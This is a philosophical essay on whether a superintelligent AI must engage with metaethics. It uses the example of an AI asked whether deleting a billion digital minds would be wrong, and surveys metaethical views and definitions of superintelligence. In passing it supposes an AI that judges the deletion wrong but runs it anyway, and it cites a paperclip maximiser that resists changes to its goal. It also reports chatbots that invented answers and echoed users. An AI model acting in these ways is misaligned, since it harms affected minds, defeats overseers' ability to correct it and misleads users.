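# Must a superintelligent AI engage with metaethics, and what would it miss if it did not?

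## The question and the distinctions it needs

Metaethics is the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, how anyone could know this, and whether knowing it motivates anyone to act. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, though others dispute this definition. Would such an intellect have to engage with metaethics, or could it far surpass people in almost every domain and still be bad at this one, or ignore it? Two people can give opposite answers without disagreeing, because "engage" and "have to" can each mean more than one thing.

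Suppose an AI that outperforms every human in science and strategy runs a data centre hosting a billion digital minds, programs that think and feel much as people do. The operator wants the hardware for another project and asks the AI whether it would be wrong to delete the minds.

At face value this is an applied question, about one act in one set of circumstances, and much of the answer depends on facts, such as whether backups exist, whether anyone promised the minds that they would keep running, and what the freed hardware would do. A system that leads the world in science should handle most of this well. But the facts can't settle the question without a moral principle, and which principle to accept is a normative question. One possibility is that killing is wrong because of the good experiences it prevents, in which case deleting a billion minds to make room for two billion happier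 ones might be an improvement. Another is that every mind has a right not to be killed, regardless of the numbers. PhilPapers' *Meta-ethics*, a summary page in an online index of philosophical research, divides the work similarly: applied ethicists propose solutions to practical moral problems, normative ethicists defend very general principles, and metaethicists study the "ultimate status and grounding of ethics".

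The metaethical question comes up once somebody asks about the quarrel between those two principles. Their defenders both assume that "wrong" means something and that one of them may be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* describes the subject as an attempt to step back from a moral debate and examine what its participants take for granted. For the AI and its operator, that comes to four questions:

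- Meaning: does the sentence "deleting them would be wrong" describe the deletion, or does it do something else, such as express opposition to it?
- Truth: is there a fact about whether the deletion is wrong, and if so, what sort of fact?
- Knowledge: the AI can measure the power the minds consume, but no instrument registers wrongness, so what would count as evidence?
- Motivation: if the AI concluded that the deletion was wrong, would it have a reason to hold back, and would it in fact hold back?

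Hume's remark that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" suggests that even a very good scientist could not skip all this. On the usual reading, any valid argument from the facts about the deletion to a moral verdict needs at least one evaluative premise, such as that suffering is bad. Early in the twentieth century, G. E. Moore made a related argument about goodness and pleasure that also applies here. Suppose the AI establishes that the deletion would reduce the total amount of pleasure. Somebody who accepts this, and who understands every word, can still ask whether the deletion is wrong. That question is open in a way that "does reducing pleasure reduce pleasure?" is not. So thinking that an act reduces pleasure is different from thinking that it is wrong.

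Moore then inferred that the properties must differ too, but this does not follow. Someone can wonder whether water is H2O even though it is. Moore's argument still shows that the AI cannot derive a moral verdict from its knowledge of physics by definitions alone. Whether science could discover wrongness is a separate question, on which the main positions in metaethics differ.

### What the main positions make of the deletion

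Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Naturalists among them identify moral facts with natural ones, such as facts about happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* describes natural facts as those that people can investigate by broadly scientific methods, but adds that there is much less agreement about which facts those are. A naturalist might tell the operator that the wrongness of the deletion just is something like the minds' loss of welfare, and that a system superhuman at science is well placed to find that wrongness once it knows which natural fact to look for.

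Non-naturalist realists think moral properties are distinct from any that natural science would recognise. On their view, the deletion could be wrong even if the AI's completed physics and psychology included nothing about wrongness. These realists need to explain how moral properties relate to natural ones and how anybody learns about them. Some answer by comparing morality with mathematics, and if they are right, the AI's skill at proof may help it more than its skill at experiment.

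Constructivists hold that there are moral truths, but that these are constituted by what agents would agree to under some specified conditions of choice (the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*). The AI would have to work out whether agents choosing under those conditions would permit the deletion, and the answer would depend heavily on whether the digital minds are among the choosers. Cuneo's *Moral Stance-Independence* gives a rough test for whether this counts as realism: a fact is stance-independent if one can tell the full metaphysical story about it without mentioning any attitude, actual or counterfactual. "What agents would agree to" is a counterfactual attitude, so constructivism fails this test, and most classifications put it with anti-realism (the denial of realism). This classification is awkward because constructivists also want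 moral truths to be objective and binding.

Expressivists deny that the AI's sentence reports a fact in the first place. "Deleting them would be wrong" expresses an attitude, something like opposition, and may also be a way of telling the operator not to do it. One might expect an expressivist to add that the sentence is therefore never true, but recent expressivists mostly don't. On their view "it is true that the deletion is wrong" commits a speaker to nothing beyond "the deletion is wrong", so anyone who sincerely makes the second claim may make the first. Their harder job is to explain why moral sentences obey logic when attitudes seem not to. (An AI with no attitudes at all could still use the word competently on this account, just as people can use moral terms without having the corresponding feelings.)

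An error theorist agrees with the non-naturalist about what moral talk is meant to describe but thinks the world contains nothing of the kind. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) compares the view to atheism, which holds that believers talk about God but there is no God. If error theory is right, it is untrue that the deletion would be wrong, and also untrue that the operator has a moral right to delete the minds. An error theorist has to defend two contested claims, that moral thought assumes such things exist and that this assumption is untenable.

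Relativists think a moral claim is true or false only relative to some standard, such as the conventions of a society. Deleting the minds might be wrong by the conventions of the operator's country and acceptable by those of another, so the AI would need to know whose conventions the question was about, and whether these might be the minds' own, if they have any. Conventions make morality less mysterious by explaining where its rules come from. But a convention seems to give a reason to comply only when it is just or reasonable, and judging that appears to require a standard that is not itself a convention.

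Professional philosophers have not settled on any of these. The latest large survey of them, reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, dates from 2020 and had 1,785 respondents. Of the 1,719 who answered the question about realism, 62% accepted or leaned toward moral realism and 26% toward anti-realism. A more detailed question, which 1,024 people answered, broke the positions down:

| Position | Accept or lean toward | Chose this answer alone |
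|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 31.6% | 28.1% |
| Non-naturalism | 26.6% | 24.2% |
| Constructivism | 20.8% | 17.7% |
| Expressivism | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Error theory | 5.3% | 3.9% |

Relativism was not among the options. The realist majority splits almost evenly over what kind of thing a moral fact is, the question that would matter most to an AI trying to find one. At most 58% endorsed a realist answer to the detailed question, slightly less than the 62% who did so on the simpler one. Some self-described realists probably chose constructivism or "other", but fewer people answered the detailed question, so the gap may mean nothing.

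When two equally informed and intelligent people reach different moral conclusions, it is hard to see why either should be confident. A superintelligent AI would escape this problem only if it were also better than humans at moral reasoning, and being better at science and strategy doesn't establish that. Because people disagree so widely, the operator would also have no agreed answer to check the AI's answer against.

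If realists and their opponents are only recommending different concepts to each other, an AI that ignored metaethics would miss only a dispute over vocabulary. *A Second-Order Moral Twin-Earth* (2026), a short paper in the journal *Ratio*, argues against this deflationary reading. It describes two parties who plainly disagree about whether there are real norms, and contends that, given what each side is committed to, nobody can translate their dispute into rival proposals about how to talk. The paper targets one deflationary strategy and others may fare better, but it gives a reason not to dismiss the questions as empty before looking at them.

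### Capacity, inquiry and uptake

"Engaging with metaethics" can mean at least three things, and an AI could do one without the others.

Capacity is the ability to reason about metaethics well. The AI has it if it can lay out Moore's argument when the operator asks, find the step where it goes wrong, and say something new and defensible about what follows. Inquiry is using that ability. A system may have the capacity for years and never use it, because nobody raises the subject and its work never requires it. Asked about the deletion, it might apply whatever moral standard its developers trained into it and never examine whether that standard has any basis. Uptake is letting the result of inquiry affect what one does.

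An AI shows uptake if its inquiry changes what it does, even if it isn't obeying a moral truth. For example, it might end up unsure whether there are any moral facts, and for that reason recommend archiving the minds instead of deleting them, since archiving can be undone. An AI that became convinced of error theory and stopped giving moral advice would also show uptake, though most people would regret the change. An AI would show no uptake if it had the capacity for the inquiry, carried it out, and wrote up its conclusion that the deletion was wrong, but ran the deletion script anyway.

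Some metaethicists would say that metaethical inquiry should not change anything, because they think metaethics makes no substantive moral assumptions and has no practical implications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it dubious that any recognisable view about the nature of ethics could be free of both. The archiving case supports this doubt, because uncertainty about the status of morality is enough to change the recommendation without any new normative principle, although only for an AI that already prefers to keep its options open.

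### Three readings of "must"

Someone who says that a superintelligence must engage with metaethics may mean that this is true by definition, just as a bachelor must be unmarried. Under that definition, a system that is hopeless at metaethics would not count as a superintelligence, but the definition does not rule out such a system commanding every laboratory and army on Earth.

Or they may mean that the engagement is needed in practice, so that a system without it would fail at its task. This depends on the task. An AI that designs turbines presumably doesn't need metaethics. An AI whose operator has told it to do whatever is right seems more likely to need it, but even then the need is not obvious. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton, a moral realist at the University of Michigan, points out that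 statisticians still argue over whether Bayesian methods are the right account of evidence, but nobody has to resolve the argument before building a robot that learns about its surroundings. Engineers can build a robot whose conclusions the rival schools would all roughly accept. Railton suggests a similar approach to morality, in which developers build systems that can learn from the practices people already use to criticise and correct one another. On nearly every theory, those practices take impartiality and reciprocity seriously.

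Railton still leaves room for metaethics. He thinks we cannot reduce ethics for AI to polling, because public opinion has changed a great deal in 200 or 300 years, in some ways for the better, and a decent system must allow for further correction. Saying what counts as correction is already metaethics, but the designers could do that thinking and the AI could inherit the result. So saying that metaethics is "needed in practice" leaves open whether the AI or its designers need it. His proposal also works best where the theories overlap, and they may not overlap much on a billion digital minds, a case with no precedent in existing moral practice.

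The remaining reading is that rationality requires engagement, so a system that neglected metaethics would be open to criticism as irrational even if the neglect harmed nothing it cared about. This reading is modeled on Kant, who thought the concept of a rational agent was enough to ground two demands. The first is to take the necessary means to one's ends or else give up or adjust the ends. The second is to treat oneself and others always as ends and never solely as means. An AI that excels at strategy presumably meets the first demand most of the time, and that demand would require it to do some metaethics if this were a necessary means to one of its ends. The second would bear directly on the deletion if the digital minds count among the "others". Many philosophers accept the first demand but deny that reason alone establishes the second. Even the second covers only how an agent treats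 people and doesn't require it to study the foundations of ethics. An argument that rationality requires metaethics therefore needs another step, perhaps that a rational agent must be able to justify its own principles.

Such a requirement is also weak evidence of how a system will behave. People often violate rational requirements, so even a sound argument that inquiry is rationally required would not show that any actual system would inquire.

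Each grade of engagement can go with each reading of "must", which gives nine claims, and one can accept some and reject others without contradiction. For example, capacity might follow by definition while uptake does not. If "superintelligent" describes how well a system reasons across domains, it plausibly covers reasoning about metaethics, but the system may still not act on its conclusions. A tax lawyer who knowingly evades her own taxes is no worse at tax law for it. Motivational internalists would resist the comparison with morality, because they hold that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. A Kantian could instead hold that reason requires uptake of any rational agent, but that "superintelligence" is a loose label from which nothing follows. Someone with no view about definitions or Kant could think that inquiry is needed in practice for an AI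 that must decide what to do with a billion minds, but pointless for one that designs turbines.

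## The argument from the definition of superintelligence

The quickest way to get from superintelligence to metaethics is through the definition. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.
2. Metaethics is one of those domains.
3. Greatly exceeding humans in metaethics requires reasoning about it better than they do.
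4. So a superintelligence reasons about metaethics better than humans do.

The argument is not quite valid as it stands, because "virtually all" allows exceptions and metaethics could be one. Virtually all mammals bear live young, for example, but the platypus is a mammal that lays eggs. Anyone who wants a guaranteed conclusion has to drop "virtually", and then needs a reason to accept such a demanding definition.

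### Good and Bostrom

The mathematician I. J. Good did use the demanding version. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good then argues, in the same way as above, that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. The inference works just as well for metaethics, which is clearly an intellectual activity too.

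But perhaps nobody will ever build a machine that fits Good's definition of ultraintelligence. In the intelligence explosion he described, each machine designs a better successor, which requires only skill at machine design. A machine that was superb at engineering and useless at metaethics could start the explosion without meeting the definition. So we can learn very little from the definition about which machines will come first or which will matter most.

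Bostrom's definition in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is looser. It requires an intellect far better than any human mind in "practically every field", with scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills as examples. General wisdom is the closest of these to metaethics, and it is hard to see how a morally obtuse system could have it. But plenty of wise people have no theory of what "wrong" means, so the list does not clearly include metaethics.

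Both definitions compare the machine with individual people. Bostrom says that the scientific community is not a superintelligence, partly because it is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect. The argument's conclusion is therefore more modest than it sounds. Many people have worked on metaethics over centuries, and a system could reason better than any one of them without settling the questions they have collectively failed to settle.

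Bostrom (2012) later uses "intelligence" more narrowly in *The Superintelligent Will*, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He says an agent could be flawless at this and still lack some faculty it would need to fully comprehend objective moral facts, if there are any. He adds that an agent could even be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. So the definitional argument needs the older, field-by-field notion of intelligence. Someone who starts with that notion and then cites an AI's brilliant planning as evidence that it is superintelligent has switched definitions.

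### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, tried to define intelligence without listing fields at all. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) surveys definitions from psychology and AI and boils them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turn this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

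The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, which for this purpose is just a rule. It takes the history of the interaction so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets. The goal comes in here, since the agent's goal is to collect reward.
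- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.
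- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its expected rewards in all environments after multiplying each by its weight.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure. It excels in one environment with a small weight and does badly almost everywhere else.

The formula has no term for chess, medicine or metaethics. Legg and Hutter left subjects out on purpose. They do not specify the goal, and they do not say which capacities an intelligent agent must have, because they think of intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities let an agent succeed. A subject affects the score only if some environment rewards performance in it.

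That is a poor way to bring in metaethics. In one very simple environment, the agent can send one of two messages, "there are moral facts" or "there are no moral facts", and gets a reward only for the first. $E$ also contains an environment that rewards only the second. The programs for the two environments are about equally long, so the environments have about the same weight. An agent does well in both by trying each message and sticking with the one that is rewarded. The formula adds nothing for sending the true message, so a high score doesn't show whether the agent is right about moral facts. More realistic environments, in which people argue about ethics, need much longer descriptions, so any single one barely affects the total.

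A system could score far above every human on Legg and Hutter's measure and still be worse than people at things they happen to be good at, which might include philosophy. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans may not do especially well on the measure compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. A system could therefore outscore people by doing better in environments they find alien.

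A defender of the argument could point to AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter cite a proof that AIXI's performance converges to the optimum in any environment where a general agent can achieve this. So if an environment of that kind rewarded good metaethics, AIXI would learn to produce it. That is a real ability, but it depends on somebody or something already being able to tell good metaethics from bad and reward it accordingly. AIXI is also not computable, so no one can build it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the measure, too, is a theoretical definition and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

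One could keep Legg and Hutter's idea of measuring intelligence across many environments but change the weights. They give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. If the weights instead reflected what matters to people, an environment full of moral disagreement might count for a lot. But somebody would then have to decide what matters to people, which is the same difficulty that Bostrom's phrase "of interest" raises.

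Some of the argument's appeal may come from the word "intelligence". Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, point out that people overwhelmingly associate intelligence with good traits, and so tend to assume that whoever has more of it has more of the other good traits too. They replace "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is extremely capable of achieving its goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. Nothing about such a machine, they say, suggests that it will be amenable to moral argument. With their term, the definitional argument becomes the claim that a superoptimizer must be better than us at metaethics. That claim seems to need a lot of support, and the definition of a superoptimizer does not provide any.

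### Of interest to whom?

Metaethics is a "domain of interest" to the universities that employ people to work on it and to the readers who buy their books. But the argument changes depending on whose interest counts.

The system's own interests can't determine which abilities count toward superintelligence. If they did, a machine that cared only about paperclips would qualify by being very good at making them, which is not what anyone means by the term.

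Suppose the definition requires a superintelligence to excel in the domains that interest people in general. Many people have wondered whether morality is more than opinion, and an operator who has to decide whether to delete a billion digital minds has a pressing reason to wonder. The definition would then cover some of metaethics. It is less clear that the definition would cover all of metaethics, because hardly anyone outside philosophy cares how moral sentences can obey logic if they only express attitudes. A system might be excellent on the parts that people care about and mediocre on the rest, though I'd guess, as most philosophers would, that the parts are hard to separate.

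Or suppose the interested party wants to predict what powerful AI systems will do, which Bostrom gives as a reason for focusing on instrumental rationality. For a forecaster, a domain matters if skill in it changes what a system does or can bring about. Persuasion and chemistry clearly qualify. Metaethics qualifies only if skill in it affects behaviour, and the dispute is partly about whether it does. The forecaster can't put metaethics on the list at the start without assuming an answer.

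The argument also depends on how finely domains are divided. If philosophy counts as a single domain, a system could greatly exceed humans in it through work in logic and the philosophy of physics, without making any progress in metaethics. If metaethics is a separate domain, it is one among thousands, and a system could lack ability in it and still exceed humans in "virtually all" domains. Legg and Hutter describe a similar problem with intelligence tests for humans, since different cultures emphasise different abilities. They call the problem of how to weight performance in different areas fundamental.

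*Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) includes moral ability in its definition of superintelligence. Lu, a researcher at UNSW Sydney, asks what new metaethical questions would arise if AI systems developed their own ethics instead of just following their designers' rules. Lu starts from a scale that ranks systems by what they can do, not how they do it, and on which an artificial superintelligence outperforms 100% of humans on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Lu then adds moral tasks to that range, arguing that they make up a significant part of everyday human thinking and that moral capacity is a significant part of being a person. It follows from this expanded definition that a superintelligence would be capable of moral reasoning "at a level no human can match".

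This is the most explicit form of the definitional argument, and its conclusion follows if the definition includes the moral tasks. But the reasons for including them support a narrower claim. Everyday life is full of moral decisions, which most people make without asking whether moral properties are natural. Lu later says that a superintelligence would likely overwhelmingly surpass humans in tasks related to metaethics too. The word "likely" seems right, but everyday moral thinking doesn't justify it. One would need to show that skill at ethics, or at reasoning in general, carries over to metaethics.

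### What counts as doing better

A chess program that has surpassed humans is easy to recognize because it beats them, and a mathematical result comes with a proof that others can check. But experts in metaethics disagree on the answers, so it is unclear what greatly exceeding them would look like.

Bostrom saw this difficulty and made his claim conditional. He writes that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". It would answer ethical questions more accurately insofar as they have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach. Questions in metaethics meet this condition more easily than it may seem.

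Moral realists, error theorists and expressivists can all agree that a better metaethicist is one who gets closer to the true metaethical theory, because such a theory can be true even if no moral claim is. Error theorists deny that it is ever true that an act is wrong, but they think it is true that there are no moral facts, so they would say that a system that worked this out had got the right answer. Expressivists likewise think their theory of what people are doing when they use moral words is correct.

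They can't agree on who that would be. Suppose one AI tells the operator that the wrongness of deleting the minds is a fact no natural science could discover, and another says there is no such fact. A non-naturalist realist would rate the first AI higher and an error theorist would rate the second higher, and neither has a standard of correctness that the other would accept.

In ethics itself, the standard for better thinking depends on the metaethical view. For a realist, the better moral thinker has more true moral beliefs and fewer false ones. An expressivist would look for attitudes that are well informed, consistent with each other and stable on reflection, and may also call the resulting judgments true. Error theory offers the least basis for comparison. If no act is ever wrong, a system can avoid error by never calling anything wrong, which takes no intelligence. An error theorist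 could still rank systems by their knowledge of the non-moral facts, or by how useful their proposed replacements for morality are.

Consistency is a test that all three could accept, because a system that contradicts itself has made a mistake on anybody's theory. Even an expressivist, who has to explain why inconsistent attitudes are a problem, agrees that they are one. But passing the test doesn't show that a system is any good, since a fanatic can be perfectly consistent. Muehlhauser and Helm also argue that any consistent set of moral principles leads to conclusions that people find repugnant.

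A better test is whether the system finds flaws that experts then concede. In 1963, for example, Edmund Gettier attacked the old view that knowledge is justified true belief by describing cases of justified true belief that, intuitively, are not knowledge. According to Muehlhauser and Helm, every new definition of knowledge since then has met with new counterexamples. Philosophers still don't agree on what knowledge is, but most accept that Gettier's cases refuted the definition he was attacking, so they can recognise good work without agreeing on the answer. If an AI produced objections of that quality to both expressivism and realism, and the people who had spent their careers defending those views conceded that the objections did serious damage, it would be unreasonable to deny that the AI was better at metaethics than they were.

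The test has limits. Experts may concede an objection because a system is very persuasive, not because it is right. Asking rival schools to judge the same objection, or having software check the logic, partly guards against this, but most disputes in metaethics are about whether a premise is plausible, which software cannot check. The test also fails in the most interesting case, an AI far beyond the experts. They can only concede a flaw that they understand, so they could neither accept nor rule out its objections. Finally, passing the test would not show that a system can build a theory, because it could find flaws in every existing theory without having a replacement.

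Passing the test would not show that the AI had found the truth, either. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner offers you twenty $10 notes, one by one, and gives you each note if you answer "yes". By the thirteenth note, "yes" is plainly the intelligent answer. Unknown to you, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth note, so someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might survive by saying "no". The intelligent answer is the one that the evidence supports, even when it is wrong. A superhuman metaethicist might likewise reason from the available considerations better than any human and still reach a false theory, and it is hard to say what would reveal the mistake in metaethics as the shot does in the game.

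We can accept that exceeding humans at metaethics means reasoning about it better if "better" means that the reasoning is of higher quality by standards the rival schools share. If "better" means closer to the truth, the claim may well still hold, but nobody knows how to check it.

Lu gives several reasons, besides the definition, for expecting a superintelligence to surpass humans in moral reasoning. Human moral judgments shift with the way a question is framed. People can't work out the implications of many ethical theories at once, and they cling to a framework once they have adopted it. A superintelligence could correct for these biases, model many theories in parallel and check a full log of its own reasoning for inconsistencies. I think most philosophers would accept that correcting for framing is an advantage, since they don't think the wording of a question makes an act wrong. It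 is more contentious to list emotionally charged stories among the things that distort moral judgment, as Lu does, because some philosophers think people notice moral considerations through emotion. An AI that removed every emotional influence from its reasoning would have taken a side in that dispute. Lu also suggests calibrating the system against data from moral psychology, which would teach it what people judge to be wrong. Those judgments are good evidence of what is wrong only on some metaethical theories.

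Measurement gets harder if the system's conclusions are strange, as Lu expects them to be. Lu writes that in the period of superintelligence, AI's own ethics will differ from human ethics "by definition", and that if it became alien or even incomprehensible to humans, that would be a significant sign that superintelligence had arrived. The definition doesn't support this, because an AI could outperform every human at moral reasoning and still reach many of the same conclusions for better reasons, just as a better mathematician still thinks that there are infinitely many primes. Incomprehensibility is also a poor sign of superhuman ability, because a broken system can be incomprehensible too. If an AI tells the operator to delete the digital minds for reasons that no one can follow, the operator can't tell whether the reasons are too deep for humans or simply bad.

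### Ability without use

Even if one accepts every premise, the argument shows only that a superintelligence would have what the first section called capacity. It does not show that a superintelligence would ever inquire into metaethics, or that any conclusions it reached would affect its actions.

Bostrom's definition concerns cognitive performance, which is most sensibly read as how well a system would do if it tried. Someone might object that a system that never does any metaethics has no performance in it to compare with ours. But if "performance" meant actual output, a superintelligence would have to be working in virtually every domain, including writing limericks and dating old furniture. Good's wording is more explicit on this point, since he uses "can" and "could".

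Bostrom combines superhuman moral thinking with a complete lack of moral motivation in the same short paper. A superintelligence could surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, he says, but it would be up to the designers to specify its original motivations. It could have the sole goal of manufacturing as many paperclips as possible, and would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Such a system might be able to write the best book on metaethics ever written and have no reason to start it. Bostrom does describe a way of getting the work done, which is to ask. People who were unsure how to evaluate some outcome could have the superintelligence estimate what they would think after long and careful deliberation. The inquiry then happens because somebody requested it and because the system's goals include helping them. Neither is part of the definition. (The philosophers Müller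 and Cannon think that a general intelligence, as opposed to a merely instrumental one, would be able to question its own goals, which is a separate argument.)

Lu's version of the argument works only if intending to do right is a task, like proving theorems, on which systems can be ranked by ability. For an AI to have its own ethics, Lu requires moral reasoning, moral reflection and what Lu calls moral intentionality, which means intending to do what is right on the basis of principles that the system worked out for itself. If a superintelligence would outperform every human at all three, uptake seems to follow from the definition. But the tax lawyer who evades her own taxes could easily form the intention to pay, and she doesn't because she doesn't want to. Lu also writes that superintelligent systems would "be able to perform" moral intentionality, which leaves open whether they would.

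If there are moral facts and motivational internalism is true, anybody who fully comprehends those facts is necessarily motivated to act on them. An AI that surpassed humans in every intellectual activity, as Good's definition demands, would presumably comprehend them and so be motivated too. Bostrom has two replies on behalf of his orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. The first is that the agent may have other standing desires strong enough to override the moral motivation. This is compatible with the definitional argument, since an AI could be excellent at metaethics and still make paperclips. The second is that an agent could plan impeccably but lack a faculty it needs to fully comprehend the moral facts. This is harder to reconcile with the definitional argument, because an AI with that gap doesn't seem to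 surpass humans in every intellectual activity.

An AI might produce superb theories about the nature of wrongness without being able to grasp that any particular act is wrong, just as a colour-blind scientist may know more than anyone else about the physics and psychology of colour. Whether the comparison holds depends on what grasping a moral fact involves. If it takes only good reasoning from the non-moral facts, the AI needs no separate faculty. If it takes something like emotion or perception, an AI could lack that and still outargue every metaethicist, although its arguments might then fail to capture the moral facts they were about.

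## Whether a system with a gap in theoretical reasoning is superintelligent

Suppose the operator's AI designs better chips than any engineer and plans better than any general, but reasons about the nature of wrongness worse than a good philosophy student. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) has a category for systems like this in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*. She defines a savant system as an AI with extreme abilities and several significant deficits compared with humans, and she calls both savant systems and superintelligences hyperintelligent.

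Schneider's savant systems are AIs that combine material from different subjects and senses and respond flexibly to new situations, which makes them general intelligences in her sense. A chess program would not qualify. Her examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which could write ten pages in seconds but made up answers, echoed their users' opinions and occasionally behaved erratically, in ways that normal adults mostly don't. She concluded in January 2025 that hyperintelligence had already arrived.

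Schneider doubts that AI will ever reach "strict AGI" (artificial general intelligence), the stage at which it matches a normal human across the board, because developers would have to dumb their chatbots down to get there. Many people expect AI to reach that stage before it surpasses humans, but a savant system could instead lose its deficits one at a time and become a superintelligence without ever having resembled a person. Schneider also writes that AI might never outpace us in every respect and might remain deficient in reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality.

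Schneider gives no argument for that suggestion, and she then says that a hybrid of language models and symbolic programs might achieve superintelligence. But if she is right about morality, a lasting deficit there would be enough to rule a system out under her definition. It requires a superintelligence to outsmart humans "in every way possible", which is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all domains".

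Schneider measures deficits against normal adults. Most normal adults have never heard of expressivism, so a system that can write a passable undergraduate essay on it is already ahead of them. A system that far surpasses humans elsewhere but only equals professional metaethicists falls between her two categories. It has no deficit, so it isn't a savant system, but it doesn't outsmart humans in every way, so it isn't a superintelligence.

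### The case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) agree with Schneider and go further. They reject what they call the linear model, in which all intelligent beings fall on one line, with narrow AI below humans and superintelligence far above.

They object partly to using humans as the yardstick. The standard shifts, since people treated chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it. It also favours whatever humans happen to be good at. Humans learn languages easily and reason badly about abstract propositions, and an intelligence with the opposite strengths would have no reason to accept a human standard.

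Their deeper objection is that a scale of intelligence may have nothing to measure. Much like Legg and Hutter, they take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but they think any weighting of those goals and environments would be arbitrary. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be an about equally plausible Model Y that gives a very different number. IQ tests don't solve this problem, because language models can beat the human average on them without having the wider set of abilities that may accompany puzzle-solving in humans.

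They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, with odd mistakes even where it is strong. In an example from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got 50.1% right. Humans get 90.1%, according to the United Nations University. The two results may come from different models, and newer models may read clocks better, but few people would have guessed that AI would solve olympiad problems before it could read clocks as well as humans do.

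Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but that this doesn't show it lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it. By the same reasoning, one silly answer about moral realism would tell us little about an AI. It would tell us more if the system did badly at metaethics however the questions were phrased. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would presumably still call that system intelligent, since they think general intelligence comes in degrees along a great many dimensions. They would rather drop the words "narrow", "AGI" and "superintelligence".

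Chilson and Schwitzgebel also explain why "savant" is a contested word. It comes from "savant syndrome", which replaced the offensive "idiot savant" and describes people who combine a disability with an extraordinary skill. Many autistic people object to it because the stereotype treats autism and savant skills as nearly the same thing. Plenty of highly intelligent autistic people have no significant cognitive deficit, and some people called savants are not autistic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Joseph Straus, who recommends seeing such skills as part of normal human variation rather than as something that exists in spite of a disability. They similarly argue that human "savants" and Schneider's systems simply have a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that is unfamiliar to people who think only of the typical human.

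A system that beats another in every domain ranks higher however the domains are weighted. The objection about weights therefore doesn't affect Schneider's strict definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to outperform humans in every domain. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect humans to keep outperforming machines at something for as long as the two have different architectures, so a system may never meet that definition. Bostrom's definition is easier to meet, but applying it requires counting domains.

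### Ten domains and one gap

Whether an AI counts as superintelligent can depend heavily on how we count its performance across domains, as some invented scores illustrate. A score of 1 matches human experts in a domain, and a score of 3 greatly exceeds them. The operator's AI scores 3 in nine domains and 0.2 in metaethics, while a second AI scores 2 in all ten.

| Way of combining the scores | Nine domains at 3, metaethics at 0.2 | All ten domains at 2 |
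|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.72 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 2.29 | 2 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.25 | 2 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 2 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so a very low score lowers the result more. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the reciprocals, here 10/(3 + 5), where the 5 comes from metaethics alone. The minimum is the score in the weakest domain. The uneven AI is more intelligent than the other on the first two measures and less intelligent on the last two, which is Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about Models X and Y.

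Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows that all four belong to one family:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

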